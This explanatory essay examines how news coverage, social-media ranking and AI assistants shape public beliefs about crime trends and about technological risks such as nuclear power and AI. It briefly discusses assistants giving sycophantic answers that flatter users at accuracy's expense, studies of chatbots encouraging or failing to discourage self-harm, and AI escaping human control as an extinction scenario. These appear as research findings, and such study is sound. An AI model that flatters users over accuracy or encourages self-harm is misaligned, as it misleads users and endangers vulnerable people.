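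The belief that crime is rising should be easier to correct than belief in a conspiracy, because many people hold it loosely and one table of crime figures contradicts it. But party loyalty affects what people say about crime, and a correct figure won't necessarily change that. No published experiment seems to have tested whether asking an AI assistant changes people's beliefs about crime trends.

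Even a very accurate assistant would help only people who ask. Suppose 100 residents of the invented city wrongly think that murder is rising, and 10 of them ask an assistant about the trend. If it finds the right figures nine times out of ten, and two thirds of those who see them change their minds, six people end up with a correct belief. A perfect assistant that convinced everyone who asked would still correct only 10. In Enke's experiment, participants often didn't think of the missing numbers, and people who feel sure that crime is rising have little reason to check. Those who ask for the latest news instead will probably get reports of this week's murders.

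### Answers that please the user

An assistant could avoid this problem by mentioning the long-run trend whenever it reports a crime, even if nobody asked. Whether it does depends partly on what its maker rewards. A company that sells advertising beside the answers, or trains its model on users' approval, has a reason to prefer enjoyable answers and long conversations, and some users would be annoyed to hear that they are wrong about crime.

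In their guide to failures in news answers, the EBU and BBC list sycophancy as one way an answer can depend too much on the wording of a question. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. It could affect beliefs much as personalised ranking does, since a worried user and a sceptical one would each get an answer that suits them. Personalisation could add to the effect if an assistant remembered a user's earlier questions about burglary and used them to choose its next stories.

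Incentives alone don't show that assistants behave this way, and the error rates above don't either, because they don't compare the answers different users get. Researchers could test this by asking an assistant whether crime is rising, with the question worded in neutral, worried and sceptical ways and sent from accounts with different histories. If the assistant gave everyone the same ten-year figures, its tone could vary without changing what people learn about the trend.

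## Do news and feeds distort beliefs about technological risk, including AI?

An assistant can answer a question about murder with ten years of figures because the police have counted murders for decades. Aviation and nuclear power also have long records, so we can compare people's fears with those records. The records for AI are much shorter, and there are none for some of the dangers people discuss most.

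### Flying, driving and nuclear power

Per mile, flying is far safer than driving. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives the American death rate in 2023 as 0.003 per 100 million passenger-miles by air and 0.53 by car or truck. At those rates, the risk of dying on a 1,000-mile journey is about 1 in 190,000 by road and 1 in 33 million by air, so the flight is about as dangerous as driving six miles. A single crash can multiply the air rate for a year, but even if that rate rose tenfold, driving would still be nearly 18 times as deadly per mile.

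Our World in Data compares sources of electricity by deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly a year's supply for 90,000 American homes. Coal causes about 25 deaths, mostly through air pollution. Gas causes about 3, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Researchers disagree about Chernobyl's eventual toll, but nuclear power would still be far safer than coal even if its true death rate were ten times higher.

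News outlets cover these deaths very unevenly. An airliner that crashes on another continent makes headlines in the United States, while most of the country's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths get no more than a local story. People killed by coal smoke rarely appear in the news, because nobody can tell whose heart disease came from a power station.

In research that the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. They put motor vehicles second and commercial aviation 17th, while a panel of risk experts put them first and 16th. If the League's members had judged danger only by the stories they saw, they would probably have rated flying as riskier than driving. The two groups disagreed sharply about nuclear power, which the League's members ranked first and the experts 20th.

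These groups were small and the rankings are decades old, but they still suggest that people can fear flying without misjudging its risk. A nervous passenger may know that the drive to the airport was more dangerous. Beliefs about nuclear power are more likely to be mistaken.

### Dread and the unknown

Slovic and his colleagues also asked people to rate each hazard on a list of qualities, and found that two dimensions explained most of the differences between hazards. Hazards score high on the first, "dread", if they seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and threaten people who never agreed to the risk. They score high on the second, "unknown", if they are new, invisible, slow to cause harm or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both. Ordinary people's judgments of risk followed dread closely, while experts' judgments followed the number of deaths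 per year.

People may fear a technology for reasons that have little to do with how many stories they have seen about it. Some of those reasons are sensible. Past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of an accident worse than any so far, and people aren't irrational to object more to risks that others impose on them. AI is new, hard to understand and mostly outside its users' control, so it would probably worry many people even if their feeds never mentioned it.

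In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues added the media to this account with a framework called the social amplification of risk. In this framework, scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaign groups and friends each strengthen or weaken the alarm as they pass on news of an accident. The public's reaction then has effects of its own, such as lost sales, new rules or distrust of similar technologies. "Amplification" has a broader meaning here than in studies of ranking, because it includes how people interpret an accident as well as how many hear about it.

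The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no known immediate deaths but badly damaged the whole nuclear industry. Slovic argued that people react strongly to such accidents partly because they learn something from them. A train crash may kill many people without revealing anything new about trains, while a minor reactor accident may suggest that the operators don't understand their own plant. A large reaction to a small accident is therefore sometimes reasonable.

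The framework also covers dangers that society plays down, as it arguably did with coal smoke. It can describe almost any reaction after the event, which makes it hard to test. It also assumes that a risk has a true size, so that a reaction can be too large or too small. For AI, researchers can measure some of the relevant quantities directly but can only estimate others from news reports, and they have no past cases for the most extreme risks.

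### Water and electricity

Exaggerated claims about AI's water use are common on social media. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 videos from 2026, includes a TikTok video warning that the water bottle on your desk won't exist in a couple of years because AI is draining fresh water.

Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. At that rate, a half-litre bottle of water would cover about 1,900 prompts. The estimate leaves out the water that power stations use. A long task, such as writing software for several hours, also uses far more water and electricity than one short answer.

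Whether a data centre uses too much water depends not only on the water used per prompt but also on how many prompts it handles and how much water the area has. A resident of a dry town could therefore have a good objection to a new data centre while being wildly wrong about the water used per prompt. Free Systems studied what videos contain, not what viewers believe, so its analysis can't show how many people have that misperception.

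### The pace of progress

People can also be too complacent. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

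| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
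| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | September 2026 |

These five mistakes are related, because most of the forecasts depended on whether the rapid progress that began in 2024 would continue. Anybody who expected it to slow down would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. There is therefore strong evidence of complacency about what AI can do, but not about how soon it will change the economy.

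Feeds probably do not explain the superforecasters' errors, because people who forecast as a hobby look up data. Members of the public may have had no opinion about a mathematics benchmark before researchers asked them about it.

### Exponential growth bias

Another possible cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to expect compound growth to add the same amount in each period. Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. Someone who notices it rise from one hour to two may expect another hour every six months and predict seven hours after three years, but six doublings give 64 hours.

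The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff describe the bias with a number α (alpha), which runs from 0 for people who ignore compounding to 1 for those who get it right:

expected growth factor = (1 + αr)ⁿ + n(1 − α)r

Here r is the growth in each period (1 for a doubling) and n is the number of periods. The table applies the formula to the invented example.

| Time from now | Actual task length | Expected, α = 0.5 | Expected, α = 0 |
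|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 3.3 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 7.1 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 14.4 hours | 7 hours |

After a year, a person who ignores compounding completely is wrong by only one hour and could easily think the forecast was going well. Two years later, the same person is wrong by a factor of nine. The bias distorts beliefs about crime much less. If crime falls by 5% a year for ten years, someone who ignores compounding will expect a 50% drop instead of the actual 40%.

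Todd admits to a related mistake about test scores. When a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Few news outlets would report that a computer now fails 96% of a test, down from 98%, but three more doublings would bring its score to 32%.

The bias can't explain everything, because superforecasters understand compound interest. Todd's early forecasts were low partly because he didn't know, and nobody did, whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between it and the older, slower one. That was reasonable, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed.

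People who underestimate the pace of AI may still dislike it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it too slow. The 22-point gap between the parties is much smaller than their 61-point gap on crime in October 2024, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

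"Too quickly" is a value judgment, so none of these respondents was factually wrong. The poll had no question about how fast they thought AI was improving. If many of them underestimate the pace, as Todd's comparison suggests, those people's worry can't come from overestimating it.

### Counting AI incidents

Journalists and researchers often use the number of recorded incidents as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The database's annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, then rose to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026.

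Both collections depend heavily on news reports, so their counts combine three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × probability that a harm is recorded

The number of recorded AI incidents rose by 55% in 2025. If people used AI three times as much as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell by about half. That could be because AI became safer or because reporters lost interest in routine failures.

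Harms can become more or less likely to be recorded over time. TIME attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to greater media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, notes that individual failures may also attract less coverage as AI becomes ordinary, and suggests that this underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. If so, the database understates the growth in harm.

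Slow harms are especially likely to go unrecorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that incident databases define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harm that accumulates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example.

Chance also affects what gets recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident, and that one such volunteer would stop searching when they ran out of time. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that editors also keep adding cases from past years. Two people who look up the same year at different times may therefore get different totals.

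Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate use from harm. They asked how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers then estimated the underlying numbers from data on chatbot use and from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

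| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by more than two fifths |

Someone who relied on the database might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous, although each conversation had probably become safer. Even so, the total number of harmful responses rose by well over a million.

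The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, including companion chatbots, which may behave much worse. They calculated a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew and a 10% probability that both rose. They couldn't classify the change in the remaining 32% of cases. A firmer answer would require records like those for air travel, where investigators examine every fatal airliner crash and airlines count their passengers.

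### Risks without a base rate

AI has never escaped human control and killed a large share of humanity, so there is no base rate for that event. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. That number is a useful summary of researchers' opinions, but it can't show whether the public's estimates are correct. AI researchers were also wrong by almost thirty years about when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem.

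Some critics think the lack of evidence is a reason to drop the subject. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. This is an argument about priorities, and a person could accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely. It also needs some limit, because people can invent more terrible disasters than anyone could prepare for.

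We can test whether feeds distort beliefs about a risk without knowing its correct probability, by checking whether the beliefs depend on things that aren't evidence. Suppose two similar groups read accurate news about AI for a year, and a ranking system shows one of them many more stories about extinction. If the groups' average estimates of the risk end up at 2% and 20%, the difference comes from the ranking and not from anything about AI.

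Researchers can also check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Somebody who gives extinction a 20% chance within ten years and a 10% chance within a century has made a mistake, whatever the true risk is.

### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi came fairly close to running the two-group test. Their three online experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw no headlines, and the others saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

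Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So a few headlines can change beliefs about an unprecedented risk, at least for a few minutes. This isn't necessarily a distortion, because someone who had never heard the arguments for extinction risk would have learned something.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated the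 impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

The result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, which one danger can use up, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A respondent can rate one danger highly without lowering the rating of another, but a newspaper has limited space and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the experiments leave open whether stories about extinction affect funding and regulators' attention.

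In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the advocates Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction. They list exponential growth bias among the reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. Their organisations want the public to act, so they looked for messages that raise concern, and those messages may not make beliefs more accurate.

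### AI in the news and in videos

North American news often warns about AI, but it is also often negative about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. However, 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to contain a cautionary lesson about AI, but this gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for their more negative tone overall.

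The comparison articles all mentioned AI or matched a search for it, so they aren't a random sample of the news. Coverage in the other regions isn't a neutral standard either, particularly where governments control the press. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that North American journalists are unusually hostile to AI.

An outlet's political leaning affects which risks its readers learn about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that 43% of right-leaning American outlets' articles about AI's harms covered misuse and 26% covered economic or environmental harm, compared with 36% and 37% for left-leaning outlets. The stories within a category could also be very different. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained of bias against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported that mortgage algorithms had discriminated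 against applicants of colour. On system failures, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones concentrated on unreliable chatbots.

People's growing reliance on AI was the least common subject in that study, appearing in 9% of articles across the six countries. Incident databases also miss this problem, partly because they rely on the same journalists.

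Videos on YouTube and TikTok are much more positive about AI. Free Systems found that videos embracing AI outnumbered those opposing it by about three to one. Weighted by views, 43% of the favourable material was memes and visual effects, 25% was help with careers and productivity, and 1% was about scientific breakthroughs. Among the hostile videos, the largest subject was the theft of artists' work, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19%. Extinction and similar risks accounted for 8% and data centres for 6%.

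If the three-to-one ratio applies to views as well as videos, videos about extinction make up only about 2% of this viewing. The ratio is shaky because Free Systems used keywords it associated with positive or negative feelings to collect the videos, and different keywords could have produced a different ratio. Readers of the analysis also objected that a person who makes or watches an AI meme hasn't expressed a view about AI, and that people sometimes watch videos they hate.

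A person who knew AI only from these videos would see many dancing animals and little sign that it was solving open problems in mathematics. This may help explain why the public underestimates what AI can do, but nobody seems to have tested the idea. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, noted that studies of AI on video platforms were rare, and UC Davis describes an ongoing project on more than 50,000 YouTube videos.

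### What ranking adds

As with crime, no published audit appears to have measured how a ranking algorithm treats posts about AI risk, and view counts can't substitute for one. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of TikTok videos that frighten people about food, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers could see when comments arrived but not when the feed had shown the videos, so they couldn't tell whether earlier viewers had returned or TikTok had shown the videos to new ones.

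Money and established audiences matter too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the programme SciShow it sponsored drew 1.8 million. YouTube's algorithm probably contributed to these views, but the group reached most of these viewers by paying creators who already had an audience.

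The direction of any ranking effect probably depends on which actions a platform rewards. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that videos about creative and entertaining uses of AI tended to get more views, likes and comments, while controversial and ethical subjects drew many comments. A platform that weights views heavily should therefore favour the entertaining videos, while one that weights comments heavily should show more of the controversial ones. When X cut its weight for replies in 2026, it may have made disputes about AI less visible to its users without making any decision about AI.

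## What makes beliefs about trends more accurate?

The most direct way to correct a misperception is to give people the right figure, and for crime trends this works well, at least for a few minutes. *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* (Esberg and Mummolo, 2018) asked Americans whether the national homicide rate was higher or lower in 2015 than in 2000. The rate had fallen by 11%, but only 22% of people who had just read about a football match answered correctly. In each of three online experiments, reading the FBI's figures beforehand raised the share of correct answers by 42 to 55 percentage points.

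In the largest experiment, with 4,242 people, some participants could earn an extra 25 cents for a correct answer. The offer raised the share of correct answers by only about 5 percentage points. So most people who answered incorrectly probably weren't just supporting their party, although 25 cents may be too little to change a committed partisan's answer.

The figures were less effective when Esberg and Mummolo put them at the end of a news article about a double homicide. The gain fell from 42 points to 27. The article without the figures made no significant difference. A newspaper could therefore correct many readers by adding a sentence about the trend to a murder report. Putting the sentence nearer the top might help more, but the experiment didn't test that.

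Politicians can also weaken a correction. When an unnamed senator from the participant's own party cast doubt on the figures, the gain shrank by about 10 points in the first experiment and by somewhat less in the second. Participants also became less confident in the FBI's data, which could make them harder to correct next time.

These experiments can't show how long a correction lasts, because Esberg and Mummolo didn't question anyone again days or weeks later. In the largest experiment, half the participants gave their views on various companies and brands between reading the figures and answering, and this short delay didn't weaken the correction. But participants may still have been simply repeating a figure they had just read. They also saw the figures only once, whereas people who follow crime news keep seeing new murder reports.

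### Corrected beliefs and unchanged policies

Learning that homicide had fallen hardly changed what participants wanted the government to do. Esberg and Mummolo asked about the death penalty, voting rights for felons and similar issues, and found no consistent effect.

Landry (2018), *Perceptions of Crime and Punitive Attitudes*, got the same result with charts. Landry showed each of 1,212 online workers one of three charts: violent crime falling from 1980 to 2016, violent crime rising from 2014 to 2016, or the fish catch in New York State. Both crime charts used real FBI data. Participants then answered five questions about punishment, such as whether courts should be harsher.

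In the sample, 47% of people wrongly thought crime had risen since 1980. Without a correction, they scored about 1.9 points higher on Landry's index of punitive attitudes than people who knew it had fallen. If the false belief caused the whole gap, correcting everyone would lower the average score by about 0.9 points (0.47 × 1.9). The chart of falling crime changed the average score by less than 0.1 points, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.4.

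The false belief is therefore probably not the main reason these people are more punitive. They may believe crime is rising because they already favour harsh sentences, or the news they watch may encourage both views. Someone who learns that crime has fallen could also credit harsh sentences for the fall.

An older experiment by Martin Gilens, which Landry describes, did find an effect. In 1998, people who learned that crime had fallen for seven years in a row became less supportive of prison spending. Landry's experiment is better evidence because it had three times as many participants and asked five questions instead of one, though its participants were younger and more left-leaning than Americans in general.

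### Where a chart begins

Landry's charts also show that the time window can matter a lot. Participants rated the change in crime from 1 (increased a lot) to 4 (decreased a lot). After seeing the long chart, their average rating for 1980 to 2016 rose from 2.4 to 3.5. After seeing the short chart, their average rating for 2014 to 2016 fell from 2.5 to 1.5.

Both groups became more accurate about the direction of change in the period they saw. But the short chart's vertical axis covered only the range of the data, which made the rise look very large. Anyone who thought that chart showed the long-run trend would have been badly wrong.

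The years a chart covers can change the trend it shows. A chart of the American murder rate from 2011 to 2022 shows a 40% rise, while one from 2007 to 2025 shows a 28% fall. A publisher can reduce this problem by using the longest comparable series and starting the vertical axis at zero, but the trend will still depend on the year the series begins.

### Yes-or-no charts

The form of a chart can make a slow trend easier to notice. Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes an experiment with more than 700 people, inspired by a lake in Princeton, New Jersey, that has largely stopped freezing. Participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winters that showed either temperatures or whether its lake froze each year. The researchers generated the data so that both charts had equally strong trends.

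People who saw the lake record thought that climate change had affected the town more and that the temperature had changed more, even though their chart didn't show temperatures. In a second experiment with about 400 people, those with a yes-or-no chart were more likely to see a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion", because the change was gradual.

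Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, defended the charts to Grist: "We are not hoodwinking people." Both charts show the same warming, but a yes-or-no chart needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can exaggerate or hide a trend. Suppose a town's average winter warms by 2°C over 50 years, and individual winters vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2°C. The table shows three invented lakes there that freeze at different temperatures.

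| Lake | Chance of freezing at the start | Chance of freezing 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow pond | 99% | 93% |
| Medium lake | 69% | 31% |
| Deep lake | 31% | 7% |

A campaigner could choose the medium lake, and someone who wanted to play down the warming could choose the pond, and both charts would be accurate.

The same device could mislead people about crime. In the invented city where murders fall by 5% a year from 300 to about 180, a chart could mark each year as above or below 240 murders. It would show five bad years followed by six good ones. Readers might think something important had happened in the sixth year, and the mayor at the time could claim credit.

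The experiments measured how much change people perceived, not whether their perceptions were accurate. A yes-or-no chart could improve the judgment of people who underestimate a trend but could push people who already overestimate it further from the truth. Showing the underlying numbers beside the chart would at least let readers check their impressions.

### Following the news

Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, tested whether seeing more news makes people better informed. In March 2024, they asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications on. Some followed news accounts, and others followed accounts about subjects such as cooking, cinema or art.

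Those with news accounts gained 0.12 more correct answers on a current affairs quiz than the other group, or about one extra correct answer for every eight people. They also became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, because they believed more of the true stories. They did not feel any better informed.

Removing untrustworthy sources seems to achieve less. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports an experiment that cut content from these sources in people's feeds by about 70% and found no measurable effect on a range of outcomes. The average user saw little of this content to begin with.

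But adding good sources doesn't always work either. When Stray and colleagues inserted news into people's feeds, they estimated that knowledge fell by 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.22 to a gain of 0.04. Altay and colleagues found a gain of 0.07 on a roughly comparable scale, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

The amount of news is a likely reason. Stray and colleagues capped news at 15% of each user's daily posts. They could add it only on desktop computers, where participants spent about eight minutes a day on average on the three platforms. If people gave news posts as much time as other posts, they got little more than a minute of extra news a day. Phone notifications can show people headlines even when they don't open the app. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, people who followed the accounts without turning on notifications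 showed no significant gains, though those who turned them on may simply have been more attentive.

The added stories may also have been poorly suited to the quiz, which asked whether political headlines were true. The stories matched each user's interests, so a football fan may have received mostly football news.

Neither quiz tested beliefs about trends. Altay and colleagues asked questions such as when the next European election would be held and which town is the southernmost in the Gaza Strip. A news account would probably have to post the murder rate to correct people's beliefs about it.

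### Ranking by approval

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides like. In one version that Stray and colleagues tested, a language model predicted how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The post's score was the lower of the two predictions:

bridging score = min(Republican score, Democratic score)

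A post had to score at least 3 to qualify. Stray and colleagues didn't systematically check whether the model's predictions matched the views of real people.

The intelligence-based ranking that Burton and colleagues tested gives each reader posts that the other side likes and their own side tends to ignore:

intelligence score = upvotes from the other side + passes from the reader's own side

A pass means that somebody saw the post and didn't vote on it.

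The table applies both formulas to an invented city where crime has fallen for ten years. A hundred people from each of two parties vote on three posts, and the bridging score uses upvotes instead of a language model's predictions.

| Post | Party A: upvotes, passes | Party B: upvotes, passes | Bridging score | Intelligence score for A readers | Intelligence score for B readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
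| Report of one attack | 50, 40 | 50, 40 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| False claim that crime is soaring | 15, 50 | 60, 35 | 15 | 110 | 50 |
| Ten years of crime figures | 45, 50 | 20, 65 | 20 | 70 | 110 |

Bridging-based ranking puts the attack first, because people in both parties want to know about it. Intelligence-based ranking shows Party B's supporters the figures they had ignored, but it also shows Party A's supporters the false claim. This method can correct a party's mistake only if the other party is better informed.

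Neither formula includes the crime rate. Approval from both parties is some evidence that a post isn't partisan propaganda, but both parties can share a mistake. When most Americans wrongly thought crime was rising, a post that confirmed this belief could have won approval from both parties more easily than one that contradicted it.

### Ranking for representativeness

A platform could instead add a term to its scoring formula that favours whatever a user has seen too little of:

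new score = engagement score + μ × (target share − share shown so far)

Here μ (mu) sets how much weight the platform gives to representativeness. In the earlier scoring example, a post about an attack scored 0.32 and ten years of crime statistics scored 0.07. Suppose the targets are 10% attacks and 5% statistics, but the user's feed so far has been 20% attacks and no statistics. The attack's score becomes 0.32 − 0.10μ and the statistics' score becomes 0.07 + 0.05μ, so the statistics rank first if μ is above about 1.7.

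Setting the targets is harder. They have to come from a reference distribution, such as the number of crimes of each type, but a feed that matched it exactly would mostly show reports of petty theft. For beliefs about trends, it may be enough to cover a constant share of each type of crime, so that a fifth fewer murders led to a fifth fewer reports of them. The ranker would need up-to-date counts, which are often unavailable, and a record of what it showed in earlier years.

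Whether a belief about a trend counts as accurate also depends on the measure used to check it. Esberg and Mummolo compared answers to Gallup's 2006 question about whether crime had risen with several official measures. They found that 82% of respondents were wrong when judged by total crime, but only 27% when judged by violent crime or homicide. A ranker that used total crime as its reference could therefore show corrections to people who were right about violent crime.

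Software must also recognise the relevant posts. Stray and colleagues removed a classifier for "nuance" from two of their rankers because it mostly responded to comment length. Distinguishing a report about one murder from one about the murder rate should be easier, but errors could still distort the shares.

A platform's engineers, a statistics office or the users could choose the reference. Some of the researchers behind the trial favour giving users more choice. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes their plan for GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and similar apps use or build their own feeds. This would avoid relying on a single authority, but people who feel sure crime is rising may not choose a feed that contradicts them.

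### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms explain and manage their ranking but doesn't require them to leave users with accurate beliefs. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling.

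That version could be a chronological feed or a feed of the posts most popular with all users. Dropping personalisation might help, since Burton and colleagues found that personalised engagement ranking led to less accurate beliefs than any other ranking they tested. But the option will change little if most people keep the default.

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to covering beliefs. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, elections, public security and public health. A regulator could argue that a feed which misleads millions of people about crime harms civic discourse. But the Act sets no standard for how accurate beliefs should be. The regulator would also need evidence that ranking caused the error, and no published experiment provides it.

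In December 2025, the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X. The decision concerned misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the kinds of posts its feed promoted. Data access could still matter for beliefs about trends, because Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, and they could use it for the missing audit of how ranking treats crime posts.

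Burton and colleagues think further regulation may be necessary, because platforms may reject rankings that threaten their business, according to the University of Copenhagen.

### Lost engagement, paternalism and state influence

Adding news seems to have little effect on engagement. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, it reduced time on Facebook by 0.38 minutes a day, or about 7%, but had no clear effect on total time across the three platforms. Users' reported experiences worsened more than under any of the other four rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that news about the other party may be unpleasant to read, and notes that the team had little chance to refine its rankers with users. Abandoning engagement-based ranking would probably reduce engagement more, since Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm increased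 their engagement.

A ranker designed to change beliefs can also be criticized as paternalistic. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms meant to shift attitudes raise "serious ethical and political questions". Current rankings aren't neutral either, since platforms already decide what users see. But a platform that ranks by predicted clicks is at least responding to what users do, whereas one that ranks to correct their beliefs is deciding what they ought to know. Showing the murder rate beside a murder report, without reordering the feed, is less intrusive. Many people may also welcome more news if offered it. When the experiment by Altay and colleagues ended, 51% of the participants with news accounts in their feeds said they were unlikely to unfollow them.

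State influence is a more serious danger. If feeds had to reflect official crime figures, a government would benefit when the figures improved and would have a reason to change what they counted when they got worse. Using independent sources would make this harder. The FBI and the Centers for Disease Control publish separate figures for American homicides, and Esberg and Mummolo found that the two series closely agree. A government that wanted to hide a rise in murders would have to alter both. Many other trends have only one official series, and for those a platform could publish its reference figures and targets so that outsiders could challenge them.

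## What does this mean for public deliberation about AI governance?

What the public believes about AI affects policy only through policymakers. News and feeds may draw more attention to some AI issues than others and turn a few incidents into symbols. Citizens then form an impression of what other people think, and legislators form an impression of what citizens want. Distortions can arise or fade at any of these steps, so claims about each step need separate evidence.

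News coverage changes what people talk about. In 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published an experiment with 48 mostly small American news outlets. The outlets let the researchers randomly choose the weeks in which several of them would run stories on the same subject. Over the following week, people posted about the subject on Twitter about 9% more per day on average. In another experiment, X's algorithm changed users' policy priorities. Neither experiment was about AI, but there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception.

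People can also be badly wrong about what others think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found in 2022 that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Researchers could run the same test for AI by asking people to guess how many Americans think it is developing too quickly, then comparing their guesses with the 64% found in the AP-NORC poll.

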